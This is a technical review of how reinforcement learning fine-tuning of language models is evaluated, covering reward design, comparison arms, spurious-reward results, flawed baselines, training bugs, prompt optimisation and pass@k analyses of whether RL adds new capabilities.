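$R_s$ is 1 if the model continued or stopped as the pharmacist did, and 0 otherwise. $R_a$ is 1 for a question that asks directly for one of the listed facts, 0.5 for a relevant but less exact one, and 0 for an irrelevant one. β sets the weight of $R_a$. Ω is 1 for exactly one question, 0.5 for two and 0 for more, so that the model can't ask about everything at once. It is also 1 for a correctly formatted stop, and 0 whenever $R_s$ is 0. Even an excellent question therefore earns nothing if the pharmacist would already have stopped. The team also tried to keep very common questions, such as whether the customer is pregnant, out of the lists of facts, so that the model couldn't collect reward by asking them every time.

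Two post-trained models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, were trained using GRPO with five responses per prompt. Other versions were trained with SFT and DPO on the same conversations.

| Model | Question asks directly for a needed fact | Stops when it should | Continues when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 13% | 16% | 98% |
| 7B, SFT | 8% | 74% | 94% |
| 7B, DPO | 5% | 36% | 94% |
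| 7B, GRPO | 41% | 93% | 94% |
| 32B, untrained | 13% | 52% | 92% |
| 32B, SFT | 11% | 87% | 94% |
| 32B, DPO | 4% | 87% | 52% |
| 32B, GRPO | 37% | 88% | 93% |

RL raised the 7B model's correct stops by 77 percentage points, but its premature stops only from 2% to 6%. This suggests that the model learned to tell when it should stop, at least in these conversations, rather than just to stop more often. It may have learned a fairly crude rule, though. The conversations typically last three to five turns, so a model that learned to stop after about four could do well without judging whether it had enough information.

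The 32B model trained with DPO stopped indiscriminately. It stopped correctly 87% of the time, but also stopped on nearly half of the turns where it should have continued.

The average scores allow a finer breakdown of the questions. When the untrained 7B model rightly continued, about 74% of its questions were relevant but not exact, and 13% were irrelevant. After GRPO, the shares were about 50% and 8%, so most of the improvement came from replacing loosely relevant questions with exact ones. DPO may have failed because its "worse" examples were irrelevant questions, which the untrained model seldom asked.

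The model could already ask exact questions before this training, so the improvement seems to come from choosing better among actions it already knew. Sampling the original model many times per conversation would test this. If it occasionally asks the right question in nearly every conversation, it mainly needs to do so more reliably, but if it succeeds only in the same 13% of conversations each time, it still has something to learn about the others.

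Each part of the reward mostly affected the behaviour it targeted. Without the stopping reward and the training turns where the pharmacist stopped, the 7B model stopped correctly only 2% of the time. Without the question reward, the model's rate of exact questions was 19% instead of 41%.

The test scores use the same kinds of judgement as the reward, so some of the gain may reflect the grader's preferences. Some may also come from better instructions, since an automatic prompt search raised the average reward on 100 calibration examples from 2.69 to 3.07 without changing the weights. A fair comparison would also test the original model with that prompt, but Wei and colleagues report test scores with it only for the model after RL.

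They also trained a 32B model on over 100 times as much data and put it into a live medicine-recommendation service. It collected complete information in 93% of cases, and its conversations led to purchases at 1.87 times the historical rate of a service with human staff. These results don't isolate the effect of RL, and sales are a poor measure of medical quality.

Unlike the OpenAI announcement, this study reports on ordinary ability. Across nine public benchmarks, medical knowledge and instruction following stayed about the same or improved slightly, but the 7B model got somewhat worse at detecting medical hallucinations.

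### A change in tool use that nobody rewarded directly

A behaviour can also change when the reward doesn't measure it. In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking to do everyday computer tasks, such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket. This post-trained model uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They gave it SFT on 892 successful runs by a stronger model, then 100 steps of GRPO on 343 tasks. They rewarded the model for completing the task, whatever tools it used.

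The model worked inside a harness, software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. In a harness called ZeroClaw, it could use dedicated tools for particular services or write general-purpose shell commands. Yu and colleagues compared 100 runs from before RL with 100 from after. Shell commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of all tool calls, and calls to the dedicated tools increased. The 22.6% was measured after SFT, so it isn't the original Qwen model's rate.

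The share of shell commands also fell among successful runs, from 13.2% to 5.6%, so a reduction in failed runs, which may contain more shell commands, doesn't fully explain the drop. The RL-trained model may also solve different tasks, which may need different tools. Comparing only the tasks that both versions solved would control for this. The SFT version already made most of its calls with tools other than the shell, so the model changed which tools it chose rather than starting to use tools for the first time.

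The success rates on ClawEval, a benchmark of such tasks, help to separate reliability from reach. Yu and colleagues gave each version three attempts per task, using the benchmark's own harness:

| Version | Succeeds in all three attempts | Succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 model | 14.3% | 39.8% |
| After SFT | 21.7% | 52.1% |
| After SFT and RL | 31.7% | 55.9% |

SFT did more than RL to increase the number of tasks the model solved at least once in three attempts, while RL mostly made its successes more consistent. But in Codex, a more complex harness, RL raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 35.4% to 51.5%. This doesn't necessarily mean the model gained new capabilities, because three attempts are too few to distinguish tasks it rarely solves from tasks it can't solve. If its chance of solving a task rises from 10% to 50% per attempt, its chance of at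 least one success in three rises from 27% to 88%, even though it could already solve the task.

RL also made the model more likely to read back a record after changing it, an action it already knew. Yu and colleagues report better recovery from errors too, although this remained the weakest of the behaviours they measured. They define recovery as solving the task despite at least one failed command. Anything that makes the model better at the tasks could improve this result, so it is weak evidence of a specific skill at recovering. The three benchmarks for this model all involve tool use, so they don't measure changes in its other abilities.

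### Seeing better or looking in the right place

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, tried to find out which part of a model's ability had changed. They ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, in four games. In FrozenLake the model crosses a grid while avoiding holes, in EzPoints it uses two cards to make 12, in Sokoban it pushes boxes onto targets, and in Navigation it looks for objects in a 3D room. They rewarded the model mainly for winning, and in some games added small rewards or penalties for the format of its response.

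To test vision separately, they asked the model simple questions about images from the games, such as how many holes a map contained. RL raised accuracy by up to about 11 percentage points. SFT on 2,400 expert games per environment didn't raise it. The table covers the three games for which they state exact success rates.

| Game | Games won, before → after RL | Visual questions, untrained | Visual questions, untrained with attention shifted to the image |
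|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 15.6% → 78.1% | 28.9% | 33.9% |
| EzPoints | 1.6% → 81.3% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| Sokoban | 13.5% → 80.4% | 25.0% | 27.9% |

To find where the improvement came from, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct answer from the model's internal activations. On FrozenLake, a probe on the vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers for the language model, stayed between 66% and 69% accurate throughout RL. The accuracy of a probe on a middle layer of the language model rose from 81% to 92%. The pattern was the same on Sokoban, and on FrozenLake with a second model, Qwen3-VL-4B.

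A probe on the untrained model's last layer identified the number of holes correctly 81% of the time, while the model itself gave the right number only 29% of the time. The probe had the advantage of learning from 720 labelled images, but the gap still suggests that the model already had much of the information and didn't use it.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a flat probe score doesn't prove the vision encoder stayed the same. In EzPoints, the encoder probe already scored 98% to 100%, so it had almost no room to improve.

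During RL, the model's attention shifted slightly from the text to the image. On a scale where 1 is the average attention per token, image tokens went from 0.340 to 0.358. To test whether this matters, Zhang and colleagues took the model from before RL and added a constant to the attention scores of image tokens in the later half of its layers. The last column of the table gives the results. Shifting attention towards the text instead lowered the FrozenLake score to 23.3%, so the direction of the shift seems to matter. The gains from shifting it towards the image are small. FrozenLake and EzPoints had 180 test images each, so the gains amount to nine more correct answers in FrozenLake and two in EzPoints.

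This supports attention as one cause of the better visual answers. The researchers didn't test the attention shift during play, so it doesn't explain the much larger gains in the games. In EzPoints, poor vision can't have been the main obstacle. A model that reads each card correctly 82% of the time should read both correctly in about two-thirds of games, yet before RL the model won only two of 128. To win, it has to choose a number, an operator, the other number and an equals sign, each in a separate turn. RL must mostly have taught it that procedure.

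Even at this low starting rate, RL had some wins to reinforce. If every deal is equally hard, a 1.6% win rate means that about 12% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one win, or roughly 280 of the 2,400 groups in a run of 150 steps. EzPoints also gave partial credit for a correctly formatted response. So RL could have produced the entire jump to 81% by making a rare behaviour common.

Sokoban results are harder to interpret because a box pushed into a corner can't come out again, so the model has to plan several moves ahead. RL may have improved its planning, or only made it choose good plans more often. Asking Zhang and colleagues' model to count boxes before RL can't show which happened. That would require giving the pre-RL model many attempts at the same puzzles to see which ones it could already solve. The visual questions also all come from the games, so they don't measure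 whether the training damaged the model's vision elsewhere.

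## Comparing the untrained model with reinforcement learning variants

A model can score higher after RL for reasons other than the reward. It may only have learned to put its answer where the checking program reads it. The untrained model (the starting checkpoint, before the new RL) may have had a poor prompt, or the test may be too small to show a real difference between the two models. Researchers separate these causes by adding comparison arms, which are versions of the model that get only some parts of the treatment.

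### What each arm isolates

| Arm | What the model gets | What it supports if RL with the full reward does better |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | Ordinary instructions, no new training | Something in the whole procedure raised the score |
| Tuned prompt | The best instructions a search can find, no new training | Changing the weights did more than better instructions |
| Few-shot prompt | A few worked examples in the prompt, no new training | Changing the weights did more than showing the model the task and format |
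| Extra sampling | Several responses per question, at the same total cost as RL | Training was a better use of the computing |
| SFT on its own correct answers | Training to imitate the responses that the checker accepted | RL added something to practising successes, such as learning from failures |
| Format-only reward | The same RL, rewarding any answer the checker can read | Rewarding correctness mattered |
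| Random reward | The same RL, with a coin flip as the reward | The information in the reward mattered |

"Equal cost" depends on how much people will use the model. If a training run samples 19,200 responses and the model later answers 10,000 questions, the run costs about two extra responses per question, before counting the weight updates. The untrained model could spend these on a majority vote among three responses. If RL makes responses longer, the comparison should count tokens instead of responses. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists unequal sampling budgets among the reasons to doubt headline gains. Another is that RL can turn a model's abstentions into confident answers, so a full comparison should also count wrong answers. (Sampling hundreds of responses to see whether the model can ever succeed is a test of capability,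 which is a separate question.)

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran the four trained arms on one task. In each problem, the model must filter and transform a range of whole numbers and give a single result, such as a count or a median. The starting checkpoint was Qwen3-4B-Base. For the SFT arm, Chaudhry sampled 192 responses to each of 100 problems and trained on the correct ones. Chaudhry used the best of nine settings for SFT but one fixed recipe for RL, so if RL does better, poor SFT tuning is unlikely to be the reason.

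The measured effect of rewarding format alone depended on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, the untrained model solved 67.3% of 300 test problems, SFT 69.6%, and RL with the full reward 78.8%. The random reward lowered the score to 47.7% and the format-only reward lowered it to 63.7%, which suggests that formatting contributed nothing to the gain under greedy decoding. When Chaudhry sampled responses at a temperature of 1, the untrained model scored 42.5%, RL with the format-only reward 60.3%, and RL with the full reward between 70.1% and 77.1%, depending on the training problems. By that measure, rewarding format alone produced at least half of the gain. Each control reward had only one training run, but this difference is a good reason to choose the decoding method before seeing the results.

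Chaudhry also tested whether RL beat SFT partly because RL keeps sampling from the updated model, while ordinary SFT uses responses from the original. Repeating SFT in three rounds, with new samples from the latest model in the second and third, recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The rest could come from RL's learning from failures or its much more frequent resampling.

### Starting scores that were too low

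*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) critiques seven widely shared RL papers. Some of these papers reported large gains from random rewards, from a single training example, or from rewarding a model for its own confidence. The critique compared the scores they reported for models before RL with scores for the same models from Qwen's developers or a standardised re-evaluation. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores, and in several cases even the score after RL was below the developers' or re-evaluated score for the untrained model.

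Chandak and colleagues attribute the untrained model's low scores to ordinary evaluation settings: prompts that ask for an unfamiliar answer format, programs that fail to find the answer in the response, unsuitable temperatures, short token limits and a lack of examples. If a model solves 65% of problems but writes an answer the grading program can read only three-quarters of the time, its measured score is about 49%. RL could then add 16 points without improving the model's maths.

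In *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes describes three papers with questionable evaluations. One paper on rewarding confidence tested a model with an answer format it often failed to follow. With the usual boxed format, the untrained model beat the RL-trained one. Another paper, on a method called Intuitor, compared its RL-trained model with a zero-shot baseline, but the untrained model matched the RL-trained one when given a few examples in the prompt. A third, on a method called VeriFree, tested Qwen3 models at a temperature of 0, which Qwen's documentation advises against.

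Two of the seven papers report gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, that depend heavily on the starting score. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct and random rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. The re-measured starting scores below come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025).

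| Run | Start, in the paper | Start, re-measured | After RL, in the paper | Gain, in the paper | Gain over re-measured start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random reward | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| 7B, correct reward | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| 1.5B, one example | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The last column isn't a fair estimate of the gain either, because it mixes two ways of testing. Better settings might also have raised the scores after RL. When a reader made this objection, the critics agreed that every model should ideally be retested on one set-up, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained weights were not public. They defended the narrower point that a higher score doesn't show that RL improved reasoning if different settings can raise accuracy as much as RL does.

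Wang and colleagues and the random-reward team have both published evidence that partly supports the critique. Wang and colleagues' format-only control improved the MATH-500 score by about 29 points. Rewarding correctness added another 7.4, so about four-fifths of the gain needed no information about which answers were right. They also tried their method on the post-trained version of the same model, which already answered in the expected format, and its score rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later work by the random-reward team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained 7B model's score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt.

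In the one-example paper, the same starting weights scored 36.0% or 39.6% depending on the numerical precision of the saved file. The team also reported the RL checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, which favours RL because the untrained model has only one checkpoint.

### Seeds and thirty-question tests

Hochlehnert and colleagues studied how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They tested nine models with 20 random seeds each. On AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 questions, changing only the seed moved a model's score by up to 15 percentage points. Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on a different computing cluster moved them by up to 8.

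Some of this follows from the size of the test. One question in 30 is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each question, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx 0.091,$$

or about 9 points, so a 95% interval extends about 18 points in each direction. For the difference between two models tested independently, the standard error is about 13 points. A five-point improvement on such a test means very little.

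Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. This reduces the noise from a model answering the same question differently each time. Reducing the noise from the choice of questions requires more questions, since a different set of 30 might happen to suit one model better.

"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" retested published models with the same software and suitable settings for each. Many of these models came from continued RL on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a post-trained reasoning model that scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. One of them, Open-RS1, scored 28.9%, although its developers had reported large gains. Only DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, improved clearly across the benchmarks. RL worked better on base models. Oat-Zero, one such method, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500 under the same test conditions, so poorly measured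 baselines don't explain every gain. The tests were small, so they could easily have missed a real gain of a few points in the models that showed no clear improvement.

Token limits can distort a comparison in either direction. A short limit lowers the scores of models that reason at length, and RL often lengthens responses. On Chaudhry's hardest test set, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of the RL-trained models' responses, too many to draw a conclusion from that set.

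### Why random rewards sometimes work

In theory, a random reward should teach a model nothing. If a coin flip sets the reward, a response's advantage A has nothing to do with its content and averages zero. The expected update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)\big]=0.$$

When rewards are random, each update still changes the weights, but in no consistent direction. Yet Shao and colleagues found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost three-quarters as much as correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse.

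Oertell, Zhan and colleagues looked for the cause in the algorithm. They used a two-armed bandit, a problem of choosing repeatedly between two options, and gave both options the same average reward. REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, did not favour either option, while GRPO drifted towards whichever one the starting policy already chose more often. They found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with random rewards. Two methods without GRPO's shortcuts left the model's performance flat, while GRPO improved it with one seed and worsened it with another.

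Clipping is one possible reason for the drift. With a limit of 20%, a token at 2% probability stops gaining at 2.4%, while a token at 85% can never reach its limit of 102% because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens more often than for common ones, which would help a model whose most common approach is also its best. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code as part of its reasoning. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by a co-author of the random-reward paper, reports that RL with spurious rewards raised the share of such responses from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it.

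There are at least two competing explanations for the gains from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems during pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, the model can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to guide learning, and found that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models. They give more weight to how strong the model already is. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping.

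In *Mirage or Method?*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested when such results hold. They used pass@k to measure how well Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained one, could do each task, then trained both with the same set of rewards. "Operation" in the table is a set of puzzles with newly invented maths symbols, on which they found no sign of contamination. SynLogic is a set of logic puzzles that both models nearly always failed.

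| Model and test | Untrained | Correct reward | Random reward | Format-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Correct rewards helped in every case. Random rewards helped mainly where the model could already do the task, including on the uncontaminated Operation puzzles, so contamination can't fully explain the gains. There are exceptions, such as Qwen's gain on SynLogic. The low starting scores are a problem here too, because Hochlehnert and colleagues measured untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 64.6% on MATH-500, higher than its score in these experiments after training with random rewards.

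These findings matter for continued RL on a narrow behaviour because the starting checkpoint can, by definition, already produce that behaviour. Uninformative rewards are most likely to look useful in this case, so control arms are most needed here. But random rewards can themselves change performance, and a single random-reward run can drift in either direction. Chaudhry's run made only one update per batch, so clipping should have had little effect, but the model still lost almost 20 points.

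### Bugs that weakened the supervised baseline

The SFT arm can also be too weak even when researchers choose sensible settings. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports two bugs in widely used training software, found while checking papers that claimed mixing SFT and RL in a single stage beats the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL.

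The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that several training programs use. To save memory, trainers often split a batch into parts, add up the gradients, and keep the optimiser on the CPU. DeepSpeed passed only the first part's gradients to the optimiser and silently dropped those from the middle of the batch. The other bug, in the program OpenRLHF, averaged the loss within each part before averaging across parts. If one part has 100 response tokens and another has 900, each token in the shorter part gets nine times the weight of a token in the longer part.

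| SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate software (verl) | 53.8 |

The optimiser bug lowered only the baseline, because the mixed methods ran on verl, which did not have the bug. With correct SFT, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on maths tests, against 53.2 for the best mixed method. Settings mattered about as much as the bugs. Using one earlier paper's learning rate, batch size and schedule reduced the SFT score from 53.8 to 48.3. The mixed methods kept a small advantage only on tests outside maths, where the best of them scored 62.5, against 59.9 for SFT followed by RL.

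These experiments used examples from a stronger model, but the same software also trains models on their own correct answers. Limozin and colleagues found the problem by training the same baseline in two independent programs, which is a fairly easy check to run when a conclusion depends on SFT performing worse.

### Prompt optimisation against RL

A hand-written prompt may also be too weak a baseline. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with an automatic prompt search, also called GEPA, on Qwen3 8B, a post-trained model. GEPA runs the model on a few training examples, then has a language model read the attempts, scores and any written feedback, and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those examples, GEPA tests it on a validation set. It mostly builds on prompts that are the best so far on at least one validation example, so it can combine lessons from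 different prompts.

| Task | Default prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GRPO sampled 24,000 responses per task, and GEPA at most about 7,000. GEPA scored higher on five of the six tasks, though by less than a point on LiveBench-Math. One weakness of the comparison is that GEPA received written feedback, such as an explanation of what went wrong, while GRPO received only a number. Another is that one default HotpotQA prompt contained only an instruction to take a question and a summary and produce a query, which left a lot of room for better instructions. GRPO also gained only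 one point on HotpotQA, and a different RL recipe might have done better.

Later work found that the result depends on the task. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, tried GEPA on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and it helped on IFBench but not on AIME. To find out why, they had the model generate 16 prompts and sampled 128 responses to each question with each prompt. On IFBench, some prompts were clearly better than others. On AIME, random variation between responses hid most of the difference between prompts, and a prompt that helped with one question often hurt with another. Searching with just two carefully chosen AIME questions did find a prompt that helped on other maths tests, so a good prompt may exist even when a prompt search fails to find it.

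*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites another study in which GRPO's advantage over prompt search varied by task, and warns against confusing how quickly a method finds a behaviour with whether it can produce that behaviour at all. Prompt optimisation and RL can also be combined. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) keeps the original prompt in its RL-only runs and separately reports runs that add an optimised prompt before or after training. Testing the weights from before and after RL with both the original and optimised prompts shows how much RL and the prompt each contribute. Without all four scores, a gain from the prompt can be mistaken for a gain from RL, as it could in the pharmacist study.

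### A design for one narrow behaviour

Suppose a team wants a post-trained model to write "not found" when a document doesn't contain the answer to a question, instead of inventing one. Each question comes with two documents, the original and a copy with the answer removed. The model must end each response with either an answer or "not found". It succeeds on a question only if it answers correctly from the original and writes "not found" for the copy, so a model that always writes "not found" scores zero.

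The team sets aside 1,000 questions for training, 200 for validation and 600 for the final test. It also needs some documents from a different source. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that models trained with RL on a benchmark's training questions scored nearly as well as models trained with RL on the test questions, so a test drawn from the same source may be a poor measure of performance on other material.

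All seven comparison arms from the first table fit this task. The prompt search and the SFT arm use the same training questions as RL, and the team puts as much effort into tuning them as into tuning RL. The format-only arm rewards any response that ends in one of the two permitted ways. The extra-sampling arm takes a majority vote over responses generated with the tuned prompt. Each of the four trained arms, including the full-reward arm, gets five seeds, for 20 runs. The team tests every trained model with both the default and the tuned prompt, and separately tests retained abilities.

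Before training, the team writes down one main comparison: full-reward RL against whichever of the tuned and few-shot prompts does better on the validation questions, with the same prompt for both models. Because both answer the same questions, only the questions on which they disagree affect the difference. Let b be the share that only the RL-trained model gets right and c the share that only the untrained model gets right, with d = b − c. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the test needs about

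$$n\approx\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{b+c}+0.84\sqrt{b+c-d^2}\big)^2}{d^2}$$

questions. If the team expects scores of 70% and 75%, with b = 12% and c = 7%, this gives about 594. Two separate sets of questions would need about 1,250 each.

Suppose one RL-trained model performs exactly as expected on the 600 questions, so that it alone succeeds on 72 and the untrained model alone succeeds on 42. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model. The statistic is (72 − 42)²/(72 + 42), or about 7.9, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. The RL-trained model's success rate is 5 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 8.5 points.

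That interval accounts only for the choice of questions, but another training run might also score higher or lower. If the five runs' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of their mean is 2/√5, or about 0.9. Combining this with the 1.8-point standard error from the choice of questions gives about 2.0, so a five-point average gain has an interval of roughly 1 to 9 points. With only five runs, the team should also report each run's result.

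The other arms then help the team decide how to act on the gain. If SFT on the model's own correct answers does equally well, the team can use that simpler method. If the format-only reward does equally well, the model mostly needed to learn how to end its responses. If the RL-trained model's lead over the tuned prompt is too small to matter, the team can skip the training, unless the longer prompt would cost more over the time the model is in use than the training run.

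## Whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities the starting checkpoint lacked

A higher score after RL may mean that the model has become more reliable on questions it could already solve some of the time, or that it can now solve questions it couldn't solve before. Telling these apart requires running both the starting checkpoint and the RL-trained model many times on each question to see which questions each can solve at all.

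### Curves that cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that current RL methods only improve reliability. They compared models by pass@k, typically giving each model between 128 and 1,024 attempts per question. For maths, they started from the base models Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For code and questions about images, they started from post-trained models because RL on a base model tends to be unstable and less effective for those tasks.

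With one attempt, the RL-trained models scored higher than their starting checkpoints. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting checkpoints caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, one of the maths benchmarks, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from the competition math dataset Omni-MATH. They tested the trained model on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

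| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement and hardly changed pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by only about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. So the narrowing may come more from long training on a small set of problems than from RL itself. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, all scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256.

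On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of about 50 programming problems, a coding model that started from the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M solved one that its starting checkpoint had failed, and failed four that the checkpoint had solved.

Models can guess a correct final answer, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning in each model's solutions to the hardest questions it solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed 12 questions that the base model seemed able to guess without reasoning. The base model then had a sound solution for five of six hard questions, excluding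 one unclear case, and the RL-trained model for four of six.

The sample of AIME questions is very small, and the solutions may have been checked leniently. One of the two AIME solutions printed as correct reaches the right answer, 73, only because two errors cancel. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

### Questions lost and gained

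Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted the questions that a model solved only before or only after reinforcement learning. They gave most models 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each maths question and 1,024 or 2,048 at each question in other subjects. They tested OLMo only on maths, with 256 attempts per question. Every starting checkpoint in this table is post-trained.

| RL-trained model | Starting checkpoint | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
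|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | Phi-4-reasoning | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | Its own DPO checkpoint | 761 | 83 | 104 |

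Some of these changes are due to chance. If two models each solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, and each gets 8,192 attempts, there is about a 47% chance that exactly one of them succeeds. But chance alone should produce roughly equal gains and losses, and by McNemar's test, ProRL's split of 48 to 175 is far too uneven for chance to explain. The splits for Phi-4 (p ≈ 0.26) and OLMo (p ≈ 0.12) could easily be due to chance.

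Under the formula for RL with a KL penalty, no correct response becomes less likely, and Wu and colleagues prove that such an update can't lower the expected pass@k. The observed losses in pass@k must therefore come from factors the formula omits, such as limited sampling and the way training on one question changes the answers to others.

They also measured how widely each model's final answers varied over 32 responses. For ProRL's 1.5B model, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, while the entropy of its answers, a measure of their variety, fell by half. More consistent answers help when the model's most common answer is right, but otherwise the model is less likely to produce the right one.

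### ProRL and the long training run

NVIDIA designed the ProRL training method to keep RL productive over a long run, which makes it an important test. Four members of Wu's team also helped develop it. ProRL periodically resets the reference model in the KL penalty, so that the penalty no longer counts the distance the model has already moved. With β = 0.2, two resets would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 77%, compared with 0.015% without resets, if training reached the optimum each time and sampling found the behaviour at all.

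Wu and colleagues tested ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that also supplied some of ProRL's training data. For three of the tasks, the table gives the share of puzzles solved at least once. "Start" is the post-trained 1.5B DeepSeek model.

| Attempts | Graph colouring, start | Graph colouring, ProRL | Dice, start | Dice, ProRL | Family relationships, start | Family relationships, ProRL |
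|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 88% | 0% | 18% | 14% | 84% |
| 32 | 13% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 78% | 86% |
| 1,024 | 41% | 100% | 48% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 4,096 | 90% | 100% | 86% | 100% | not reported | not reported |

The starting checkpoint solved 90% of the graph colouring puzzles after 4,096 attempts, although testing each model with one attempt would suggest that RL had created this ability from nothing. On family relationships, the checkpoint eventually solved more puzzles than ProRL did.

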